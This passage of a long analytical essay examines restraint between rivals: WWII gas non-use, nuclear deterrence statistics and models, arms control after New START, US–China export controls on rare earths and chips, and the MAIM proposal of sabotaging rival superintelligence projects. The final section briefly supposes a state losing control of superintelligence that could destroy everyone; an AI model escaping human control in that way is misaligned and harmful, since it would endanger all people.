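The main European powers all had poison gas in the Second World War, but they hardly used it against each other in battle. The obvious explanation is deterrence. Churchill announced in 1942 that if Germany used gas on the Russians, Britain would use it on German cities. Germany had a nerve agent, tabun, that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers wrongly believed that the Allies could make it too. Revulsion at gas cannot have been all that held these governments back, because Italy gassed Ethiopians and Japan gassed Chinese troops, neither of whom could retaliate with gas, and Germany murdered well over a million people in gas chambers.

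Deterrence doesn't explain why the same governments showed so little restraint with other weapons. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared the use of gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Governments had condemned all three before the war, and both sides could retaliate, but only the restraint on gas lasted. Legro attributes this to military culture. The Royal Air Force believed that bombers won wars and the German submarine service favoured sinking merchant ships, so both pressed for escalation. No major army had built its plans around gas, which suited static fronts better than fast advances.

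Unreadiness also helped restrain both sides. Britain and Germany each began the war short of gas and afraid that the other had more, and the German army relied on horses, which are hard to protect from gas. Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the stigma against gas had discouraged armies from preparing to use it, which in turn made it less tempting. Governments had agreed to ban gas shells in 1899, before anyone had used them in a major war, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 again singled gas out as illegitimate.

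These explanations overlap, and we can't test what would have happened without the taboo or without the threat of reprisal. Germany's non-use of gas in the spring of 1945 is the hardest case to explain by deterrence. Hitler's government was about to be destroyed and, like a player in the last round of a repeated game, had little left to lose. But by then it may have been unable to deliver much gas.

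### What nuclear weapons were expected to change

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could devastate the enemy's country. Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that this is no longer true once both sides have a second-strike force, one that can survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. The losing side can then still devastate the winner, so military victory no longer protects a state from destruction.

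The theory predicts that states with second-strike forces will not fight major wars with each other. Their crises should be rare and end cautiously, and neither side should try hard to change the status quo. They should also lose interest in competing for extra warheads, allies or territory, since none of these would make retaliation bearable.

Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, went further, arguing that the world might be more peaceful if more states had nuclear weapons. Good Authority, a political science site, describes a case his supporters often cite. American and Soviet leaders considered attacking China to stop Mao from getting the bomb because they thought he was dangerous and fanatical. But China's foreign policy arguably became more cautious after it got the bomb, though not immediately. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards in 1969, five years after China's first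 nuclear test.

### Counting the wars

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared thousands of pairs of states year by year and found that war was more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war dropped steeply, but smaller clashes became more common.

His results implied that nuclear weapons made a war between two states about 2.7 million times less likely, which is a suspiciously large drop. A pair of rivals with a one-in-a-thousand chance of war each year without nuclear weapons could expect one war in 2.7 billion years with them. Bell and Miller (2013) traced this figure to a computational error. Statistical software often produces such numbers when one group in the data has had no wars. The best-fitting odds for that group are zero, and the program's estimate keeps shrinking towards zero until the program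 stops at an arbitrary point.

In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) reanalysed the question with more suitable methods. They found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs, and were neither more nor less likely to have minor clashes. When only one state had nuclear weapons, minor clashes were more common but wars were not. Bell and Miller think these clashes happen because states find more interests to defend once they have nuclear weapons, rather than because the weapons protect them when they attack states with stronger armies.

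A finding that nuclear pairs are "not significantly less likely" to fight could still hide a real difference, because there have been so few chances to observe one. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs, and some of those pairs are recent. Whether nuclear weapons seem to prevent war also depends on which pairs researchers choose for comparison. Suppose nuclear pairs have fought one war in 1,000 pair-years (one pair observed for one year is one pair-year). If pairs of states in general would have fought half a war in that time, nuclear pairs look slightly more warlike than average. But bitter rivals might have fought ten, and if nuclear pairs were as prone to war as those rivals, the chance of their fighting one war or none would be only about 1 in 2,000.

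The one war between nuclear states is also a doubtful case. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. The usual threshold for a war is 1,000 battle deaths, and estimates for Kargil fall on both sides of it. The count of wars between nuclear pairs is therefore either zero or one, depending on how Kargil is classified.

States don't get nuclear weapons at random. India and Pakistan built them partly because they expected to fight each other, which would make the weapons look dangerous even if they were restraining both countries. Britain, France and the United States were allies before they had nuclear weapons, which makes the weapons look like a cause of peace when they may have changed nothing between them. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, tried to correct for two such selection effects, using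 every international crisis from 1945 to 2000. They found that the opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to use violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. This gives some support to the prediction about war but very little to the one about crises.

*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, a later reanalysis of Bell and Miller's data, shows how much the results depend on these choices. Bell and Miller had included all pairs of states, most of which have no reason to fight, and treated them as comparable. Using methods that allow for differences between pairs, the reanalysis finds only weak evidence that nuclear weapons make states bolder, but robust evidence that they deter. The statistics are compatible with a strong deterrent effect but cannot establish how strong it is.

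### Smaller wars in the shadow of a large one

Fear of nuclear war might also make smaller wars more likely. If both states are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel free to fight a limited one. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* presents its finding of fewer wars and more minor clashes as evidence for the paradox, though Bell and Miller's results remove much of that support.

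Better evidence may come from wars that states fight through others, such as the one between the United States and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added these indirect conflicts to the data and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in them. Atwell and Logan think earlier studies disagreed because those studies left indirect conflicts out. If they are right, some of the violence that deterrence prevented between nuclear states moved to countries that had no deterrent.

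The paradox also works in reverse. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) models states whose temptation to strike first depends on how well the other side could retaliate. In the model, conventional war becomes much less likely when one state has a reason to strike first, because a small war could easily become nuclear. A state that makes its missiles harder to destroy therefore reduces the danger of a nuclear first strike but also makes a border war less frightening.

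No one can be certain that a border war will stay small. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models this uncertainty. A challenger wants something that a defender holds, such as an island, and neither would start a nuclear war over it on purpose. But once they are fighting, there is a constant risk that a faulty warning or an overzealous officer will turn the conflict nuclear. Evenly matched armies fight longer than unequal ones, so they run this risk for longer.

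Suppose a war between evenly matched armies would last a year on average, and n, the chance per year that it goes nuclear, is 5%. The war then has about a 5% chance of going nuclear. If one side instead has a 90% chance of winning, the war lasts about four months on average, and the chance of it going nuclear is under 2%.

To deter a challenge, the defender must be strong enough for two things to be true. It must prefer fighting to giving up the island, or its threat to fight is a bluff, and the challenger must prefer leaving the island alone to fighting for it. Suppose the island is worth 10 to each side, a year of fighting costs each of them 4, and a nuclear war would cost each of them 100. In Schram's model, the defender is willing to fight if its chance of winning is at least

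1 − 2.5/(4 + 100n),

and the challenger would rather not fight if the defender's chance is at least

2.5/(4 + 100n).

| Yearly risk that fighting goes nuclear (n) | Chance of winning at which the defender will fight | Chance at which the challenger stays away | Chance the defender needs to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 72% | 28% | 72% |

A small nuclear risk lets the defender manage with a weaker army, because the challenger has more to fear. A larger risk frightens the defender too, and it then needs a stronger army than it would in a world without nuclear weapons. This could help explain why NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent so much on tanks and soldiers when both already had nuclear weapons. But only the defender can arm in the model, and Schram notes that some of his results would not always hold if the challenger could arm too.

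In the model, states also have a reason to strike hard, because a quick victory leaves less time for accidents. Schram suggests that this is why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so decisively. So fear of nuclear war can make wars rarer but more violent.

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, reports that India attacked air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, but that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. The theory of the nuclear revolution can explain why they stopped, but it is harder to reconcile with India's attack on those bases, since attacking weapons that a state relies on for retaliation might tempt it to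 use them before it loses them.

### An arms race that should have ended

The prediction that competition would become pointless has been the least accurate. SIPRI counted about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and found that all nine nuclear states were modernising their arsenals. China has around 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other state. France has ordered an increase, and Britain plans one. The United States is planning a missile defence system, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. If it worked, it would protect the United States as the deep shelter protected Olga.

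In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that states keep competing because they don't expect mutual vulnerability to last, since either side may find a way to destroy the other's missiles. In an earlier article, Lieber and Press estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and an 80% chance by 2017. If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of 400 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 331 silos would survive at the 1985 odds and about 16 at the 2017 odds.

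Sixteen missiles could still kill millions of people, and Jervis would have said that this is enough to deter anyone sane. He thought American planners who wanted more had not accepted what nuclear weapons meant. He may have been right about what they should have done, but whether power makes agents cooperate depends on what they actually do. States that could already destroy each other spent enormous sums on improving their ability to do so, partly because each feared that the other would become able to escape retaliation first.

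### Close calls

Fear does little to prevent a war that nobody intends. In November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the radars and found no missiles. In September 1983, Soviet satellites appeared to detect five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more than five.

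Scott Sagan, a political scientist, collected many such incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm against sabotage. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. Someone had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

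Petrov's story can support either side. Optimists can say that people who know what is at stake look for reasons to doubt a warning. But fear was the reason the base in Duluth was watching for saboteurs and the pilots were ready to take off. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert today, nearly all of them Russian or American. Missiles that can launch within minutes are harder to destroy on the ground, which strengthens deterrence, but they also leave less time to find out that an alarm is false.

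These dangers have persisted since the Cold War. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

### What inspections add to fear

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) credits a series of treaties with making these reductions easier. The two superpowers had feared each other just as much while they were building up their arsenals, so fear alone cannot explain the decline. The end of the Cold War explains much of it, but the treaties also gave each side reliable information about the other's weapons, which fear could not provide.

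Suppose a state has 400 missiles that each carry one warhead but have room for three. Satellites can count the missiles but not the warheads inside them. A cautious rival has to plan for 1,200 warheads, so it may build more of its own, and the first state then has a reason to fill the empty spaces. If inspectors can open a few missiles at short notice and count the warheads, the rival can plan for 400.

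New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with 800 launchers in total, according to Good Authority. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections didn't have to catch every violation, because 50 hidden warheads would hardly matter against 1,550. If the limit were ten, the same 50 would be decisive, so deeper cuts need stricter inspections.

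Inspections can also endanger the state that admits them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an inspection thorough enough to prove a state's compliance may also reveal how to attack it. This risk is greater for a state with few weapons, which may be one reason China has never accepted such inspections.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. But the association's *New START on the Brink* quotes a US assessment, made "with high confidence", that Russia did not go far over the treaty's limits in 2024. Restraint therefore outlasted the inspections for a time, though both sides had already planned their forces around the treaty.

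New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year but never got a formal answer, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Russia then announced that it would stay within those limits as long as the United States did. The trench soldiers followed much the same rule, but it is harder to apply when neither side can count the other's warheads. *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), predicts that both sides will fall back on distrust and worst-case planning, and both have missiles with room for more warheads. Talks on a replacement had still not started in late September, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

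On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the statement contained no steps towards limiting weapons. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

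The promise looks fragile given how earlier talks ended. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States broke off its talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and that China let its talks with the United States lapse because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In both cases, governments stopped discussing how to avoid a nuclear war just when one had become more likely.

Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposes a first step that would need little trust. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China would each promise to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers as long as the others did. By the latest figures, some of them from 2022, the United States has 659, Russia 540 and China about 492, so nobody would have to dismantle anything. The countries could count missiles and bombers by satellite, so they wouldn't need inspectors. Lewis admits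 that the promise wouldn't limit warheads or stop China from catching up. He wants it mainly to allow time for talks before all three start building.

### Judging deterrence from a world that survived

The strongest evidence for the nuclear peace is that there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb. But this record rules out only quite high annual risks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would have been 46%. At 3.8% a year, it would still have been 5%.

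The record of peace is even weaker evidence of safety if a nuclear war would have left fewer people alive to observe that record. Suppose our world is equally likely to be a safe one, where the risk of nuclear war is 0.1% a year, or a dangerous one, where it is 2%. The chance of 77 peaceful years is 93% in the safe world and 21% in the dangerous one. A calculation that ignores the effect of war on the number of observers would reduce the probability that ours is the dangerous world from 50% to 19%.

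Now suppose that a nuclear war would leave only a quarter as many people alive. Of the people in all possible histories of the dangerous world, 52% would look back on peace, compared with 98% in the safe world. A peaceful past is then weaker evidence that our world is safe, and the probability that ours is the dangerous world falls only to 35%. If a war would kill everyone, anyone who can ask the question will have seen peace, so the probability stays at 50%.

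Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect an "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Philosophers disagree about whether to correct for it. Some think we are more likely to find ourselves in a world with more people in it. That assumption exactly cancels the correction, bringing the probability back to 19%.

Near-accidents partly avoid the problem, because survivors in the dangerous world would probably remember more of them than people in the safe one. But to use them as evidence, someone has to judge how close incidents like the one with the bear in Duluth came to starting a war.

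## Trade and economic dependence between rivals

Trade can give rivals a reason to want each other to prosper, whereas nuclear weapons only give them a reason to avoid war. Suppose Dana could seize a field from Piet that would earn her 5 a year, but attacking would end all trade between them. She gains by attacking if the trade is worth 4 a year to her, but loses if it is worth 6, even if she is certain to win and Piet cannot hit back.

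This reasoning assumes that war stops trade, but *Sleeping with the Enemy* (Levy and Barbieri, 1999) shows that enemies in earlier centuries quite often went on trading. Modern governments are better at preventing such trade. *Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 2001) reports that when two countries have a dispute that kills at least one soldier, trade between them falls by about a third in the following year.

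### Angell and the First World War

The best-known argument that trade makes war foolish is in *The Great Illusion* (1910), by the English journalist Norman Angell. He argued that conquest was no longer profitable, because modern wealth consisted largely of credit and contracts, which an army could destroy but not seize. If German soldiers emptied the Bank of England, the panic would ruin German merchants who did business with London. Annexing a province didn't enrich the conqueror's citizens either, since the houses and farms still belonged to the people living there. Investors accepted a lower return on the bonds of small Belgium than on those of heavily armed Germany, so they too seemed to think that armies did little for a country's wealth.

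Four years before the First World War, Angell argued that war was unprofitable. He wrote the book because he feared that governments which believed otherwise would fight. People often misremember him as having said that war was impossible.

The First World War hardly refutes this, since it left even the winners deep in debt. It does show that heavy trade is not enough to keep the peace, because Germany fought Britain, its largest export market. Governments also cared about things besides money. Austria-Hungary's leaders, for example, thought the survival of their empire was at stake. But one war can't show that trade had no effect, since the same countries might have fought sooner if they had traded less.

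The war also began between two countries whose trade with each other had shrunk. Serbia had once sold most of its exports to Austria-Hungary. In 1906 Austria-Hungary closed its border to Serbian livestock, and Serbia found other buyers. By 1914 Serbia had less trade to lose from a war with Austria-Hungary.

### What the statistics show

Oneal and Russett looked for a general pattern by comparing nearly 10,000 pairs of countries from 1885 to 1992, leaving out most of both world wars. For each pair, they measured dependence as trade between the two countries as a share of national income, using the figure for the less dependent country.

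They put the chance of a deadly dispute starting in a given year at 0.86% for two neighbouring minor powers that traded little with each other and had gone seven years without one. If the pair traded heavily, the chance fell to 0.58%, a reduction of 32%. Trade cut the risk of all military disputes, including mere threats, by 20%. In a book published around the same time, Oneal and Russett had estimated that reduction at 43%, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method and the pairs compared.

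Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, had found almost the opposite. Low or moderate dependence made disputes less likely, but extensive dependence made them more likely. Her data covered 1870 to 1938 and included 270 disputes and 14 wars. She found no effect on wars, though 14 are too few to rule one out.

Part of the disagreement is about what dependence means. Barbieri measured trade with a partner as a share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett measured it as a share of the country's income. Suppose a country's trade is worth 4% of its income, and half of that trade is with its neighbour. The country depends heavily on the neighbour by Barbieri's measure, but hardly at all by Oneal and Russett's, because trade with the neighbour is worth only 2% of its income. The studies also cover different periods. In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*,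 Oneal and Russett (1999) repeated the analysis with Barbieri's changes, using data from 1950 to 1992, and concluded that trade still reduced conflict.

A later study, *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008), suggests that two countries' trade with each other can reduce the risk of war between them, while their trade with other countries can raise it. In its theory, disputes turn into wars because each government knows its own strength better than its opponent does. A government may exaggerate its readiness to fight in order to win concessions, and the bluff sometimes fails. Both governments are readier to compromise if war would disrupt much of their trade, but they have less to lose if they can easily buy and sell elsewhere.

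Their data for 1950 to 2000 fit this theory. For countries less than 1,000 km apart, they estimated the yearly risk of military conflict in 2000 and what it would have been if trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

| | Trade with everyone else as in 1970 | Trade with everyone else as in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade with each other as in 1970** | 3.67% | 4.81% |
| **Trade with each other as in 2000** | 3.41% | 4.46% |

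Growth in trade between neighbours lowered their risk of conflict, but growth in their trade with other countries raised it by more, for a net increase of 21%. The harmful effect of wider trade appeared in almost every test. The benefit of trade between the neighbours was statistically weaker, which Martin and colleagues attribute to poor trade records for countries in conflict.

For example, suppose again that trade with Piet is worth 6 a year to Dana and his field would earn her 5. Then Olga starts selling the same goods, so Dana could replace two-thirds of what she gets from Piet. Losing him would now cost her only 2, so she would gain by attacking him, even though the three neighbours trade more than before.

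Wider trade still has some benefit for peace. In the model, it makes a war against everyone at once less likely, because a country that fights the whole world loses all its trade. The effects also become very small for countries more than 2,000 km apart, so the percentages in the table are of little use for judging rivals such as the United States and China.

### Expected trade and uneven dependence

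These studies measure past trade, but a government deciding whether to fight must consider the trade it would lose in future. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence restrains a state only if it expects the trade to continue. Suppose Dana expects Piet to stop trading with her next year whatever she does. If she attacks, she loses only one year's trade, worth 6, and gains a field worth 5 every year, so she is better off by the second year. And if she can't live without Piet's flour, she has a reason to seize his mill before he stops selling to her.

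Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 fits this account. The United States had supplied about 80% of Japan's oil and cut it off that summer to stop Japan's expansion in Asia. Japan was extremely dependent on American trade, but it no longer had any to lose by fighting. It attacked partly to clear the way for seizing the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

Oneal and Russett tested Copeland's theory by assuming that governments expect past trends to continue. The risk of a deadly dispute was 0.58% a year when trade had been high and steady, 0.61% when it had been rising and 0.55% when it had been falling. These differences are tiny, and the theory predicts the opposite order. However, the pair with falling trade started with twice as much trade as the steady pair, so it had traded more over the whole period. Past trends are also a poor guide to what governments expect. Japan's oil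 supply didn't decline gradually, for example, and Japanese leaders could base their expectations on American policy as well as trade figures.

Dependence is also rarely equal. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that the less dependent side can use the difference as a source of power. Suppose ending their trade would cost Dana 6 a year but Piet only 2. If Dana believes Piet's threat to stop trading, she will be willing to pay him nearly 6 a year to continue. Piet can therefore coerce her even though both would lose if the trade ended.

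The power a supplier gains from being able to cut off trade depends mainly on how much harm would remain after the buyer adapts. Keohane and Nye distinguished sensitivity, how much a change hurts before a country adapts, from vulnerability, how much it still hurts afterwards. If Piet stops selling flour and Dana can buy it from Olga within a month, Dana is sensitive to the cut-off but not very vulnerable. If her only alternative is a mill that would take ten years to build, she is both.

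### Choke points

A country with hundreds of trading partners may still depend on a single bank, factory or cable that serves them all. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks of finance, information and production tend to develop hubs, because participants want to connect where others already do. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to spy on the traffic or shut a rival out.

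Their main example is SWIFT, a company in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks around the world. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government used SWIFT's data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, which made it very hard for Iran to get paid for its oil.

Trade doesn't necessarily spread power. Even when millions of firms buy and sell freely, a handful of governments may control the choke points through which their business has to pass. Most countries are then vulnerable to those governments without being able to threaten them in return. Mutual vulnerability requires each side to hold a choke point that the other can't quickly get round, as China and the United States do.

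### Rare earths and advanced chips

China mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of these metals, dysprosium and terbium, go into high-performance magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China also produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, which chipmakers need, and about 80% of its natural graphite. The United States has power over the most advanced AI chips because American companies design most of them, and even foreign factories rely on American software and equipment to make them.

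China and the United States have each used their power to restrict exports that the other needs. China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for wider American controls on chips. In April 2025, as the two countries raised tariffs against each other, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May because it ran short of rare-earth magnets. The United States put restrictions on sales to China of chip-design software and jet-engine parts, then lifted them in July after China agreed to approve more magnet exports.

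The calm was brief. In late September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms it had already blacklisted. In October China announced controls on five more rare earths and, for the first time, on foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

President Trump and President Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of that month. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that the United States lowered its tariffs, which had briefly passed 100%, and China promised to restore the flow of minerals. China suspended its October controls and its mineral ban for about a year, and the United States suspended its new ownership rule. But China kept the licences it had introduced in April, so it could still slow the supply of the most important rare earths.

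This sequence looks more like the early rounds of a repeated game than like nuclear deterrence. Both governments tried to hurt each other even though both were vulnerable, and they held back only after each had felt some of the damage. A state can use export controls to test how a rival reacts, because the harm builds up slowly and the state can lift the controls again. It can't run the same test with nuclear missiles.

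The truce has since survived a serious test. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension of its October controls by two months, to 10 January 2027. Ten days later, a new American rule came into force. Chinese companies that can't buy advanced chips had been renting them in data centres abroad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to five more countries, including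 Malaysia and Singapore.

China called the rule a violation of the truce and threatened countermeasures. Its suspension of the ban on gallium and the other minerals was about to expire, so it could have hurt American manufacturers by letting the suspension lapse, without announcing anything new. Instead, on 24 November, China extended the suspension into January.

China's dependence on American trade and technology may explain this restraint, but there are other possible reasons. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, and that Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. One Chinese scholar said that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch". Neither country came close to war over these disputes, though nuclear weapons could explain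 that as well as trade could.

The United States kept its most advanced chips out of the trade talks, according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi were friendly when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November but left the dispute over chips and export controls unresolved. They plan to meet again in Florida in December.

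### The incentive to escape

The United States and China are both trying to become less dependent on each other. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years, so that China couldn't ruin it by selling cheaply. That summer Washington let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a less powerful AI chip. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it, partly to create demand for Chinese chips and partly because relying on it would have given Washington power over China.

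Neither country is close to independence. The United States is far from replacing China's share of refining, and mines and refineries take years to build. China still needs foreign chips. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips.

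Using a choke point tends to weaken it. When China restricts rare earths, American buyers become more willing to pay for expensive mines elsewhere, and American chip controls make Chinese chips more attractive to Chinese firms. A truce that lasts two months at a time does little to change this, because companies that can't count on supplies after January have good reason to look for other suppliers now. Copeland would see a danger in this, because states that expect to lose their trade have less reason to protect it.

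Ending mutual dependence could also be dangerous if one side finishes first. Suppose Piet depends on Dana's seed and she depends on his flour, but she is building a mill that will open in three years. She could then cut off his seed without going hungry. He may use his power over her flour while he still has it, perhaps by demanding that she stop building. Dana expects this, so she builds faster and in secret. If China learns to make the best chips before the United States can refine its own rare earths, or the other way round, the side still dependent will be as vulnerable as Piet once the mill opens.

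## Threats of sabotage between states building advanced AI

Export controls slow a rival's AI projects without destroying them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a government that expected its rival to gain an unbeatable lead would go further and sabotage the rival's project before it was finished.

Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had it might be able to dominate all the others, perhaps by neutralising their nuclear weapons. A state that built it and lost control of it could destroy everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to stop any state that tries to build it, and a state that expects to be stopped has little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

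Suppose Olga wants to build a machine in her barn that would make every bomb but hers useless. Dana and Piet could burn down the barn before she uses the machine. If Olga expects them to, she may never start building it.

### A prediction and a recommendation

For a threat of sabotage to work, the state making it has to detect its rival's AI project, judge that it has gone too far and be able to disable it. The two states then have to avoid a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an escalation ladder that starts with spying and covert sabotage, goes on to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres, and ends with attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down before the next.

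They think states are already in this situation, though their TIME essay, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, said only that they expected MAIM to "become the default regime". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that AI projects are easy to attack. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the best chips come through fragile supply chains.

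Their recommendation is separate from this prediction. They want states to tell each other which projects they would attack, build data centres far from cities, leave those centres open to sabotage and accept inspections. States might even install jointly controlled off-switches. This could be good advice even if states would not threaten sabotage of their own accord, and the prediction could come true in a way that made everyone less safe.

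### Detecting a project and deciding that it has gone too far

A rival can count chips and photograph data centres but still may not know how close a project is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that better algorithms also matter and are much harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less than its American competitors. Arnold also expects states to hide their progress and spread false information about it.

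False alarms are as dangerous as missed breakthroughs. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of being close to superintelligence in a given year, and spies raise the alarm 90% of the time if it is close and 10% of the time if it isn't. An alarm is then right only 32% of the time. Suppose also that a strike would do the attacker 10 units of harm, including the risk of retaliation, and being dominated would do it 100. If a strike is sure to work, it is worth making whenever the attacker is more than 10% sure that the rival is close, and this threshold falls as the harm from being dominated rises. The state therefore attacks after an alarm, and about two-thirds of such attacks hit a project that wasn't close to superintelligence.

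Inspections would help a great deal. If they cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, 83% of alarms would be correct. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could threaten sabotage to demand inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is circular. A state that can't tell whether its rival has crossed a line can't credibly threaten to punish it for crossing, so it would have to threaten something else to get inspectors in.

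Even with good information, states may not agree on what counts as going too far. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to draw the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement, build better systems and so speed up the research. A small lead could then grow into an overwhelming one. MIRI replies that AI will take over research gradually, so a state can approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Rivals that waited until the recursion had begun would also have very little time to respond.

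Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. This argument is reasonable for a single dramatic act, but less convincing for a project that advances every week, because no particular week's work looks like the one that will provoke an attack. In the experiments with a collective catastrophe, groups did far worse when they didn't know where the threshold was.

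### Whether sabotage would be enough

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that the threat of sabotage may not persuade a state to stop its AI project. The state loses the project whether it stops or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well continue.

Suppose the machine in the barn is worth 100 to Olga and costs her 1 to build. If her neighbours, Dana and Piet, can stop her 90% of the time, her attempt is still worth 10 on average, so she builds it. Sabotage alone deters her only if it works more than 99% of the time. If it works 90% of the time, Dana and Piet must also inflict a further loss of more than 10 whenever they stop her, perhaps by burning her house. If it works half the time, that further loss must be more than 98.

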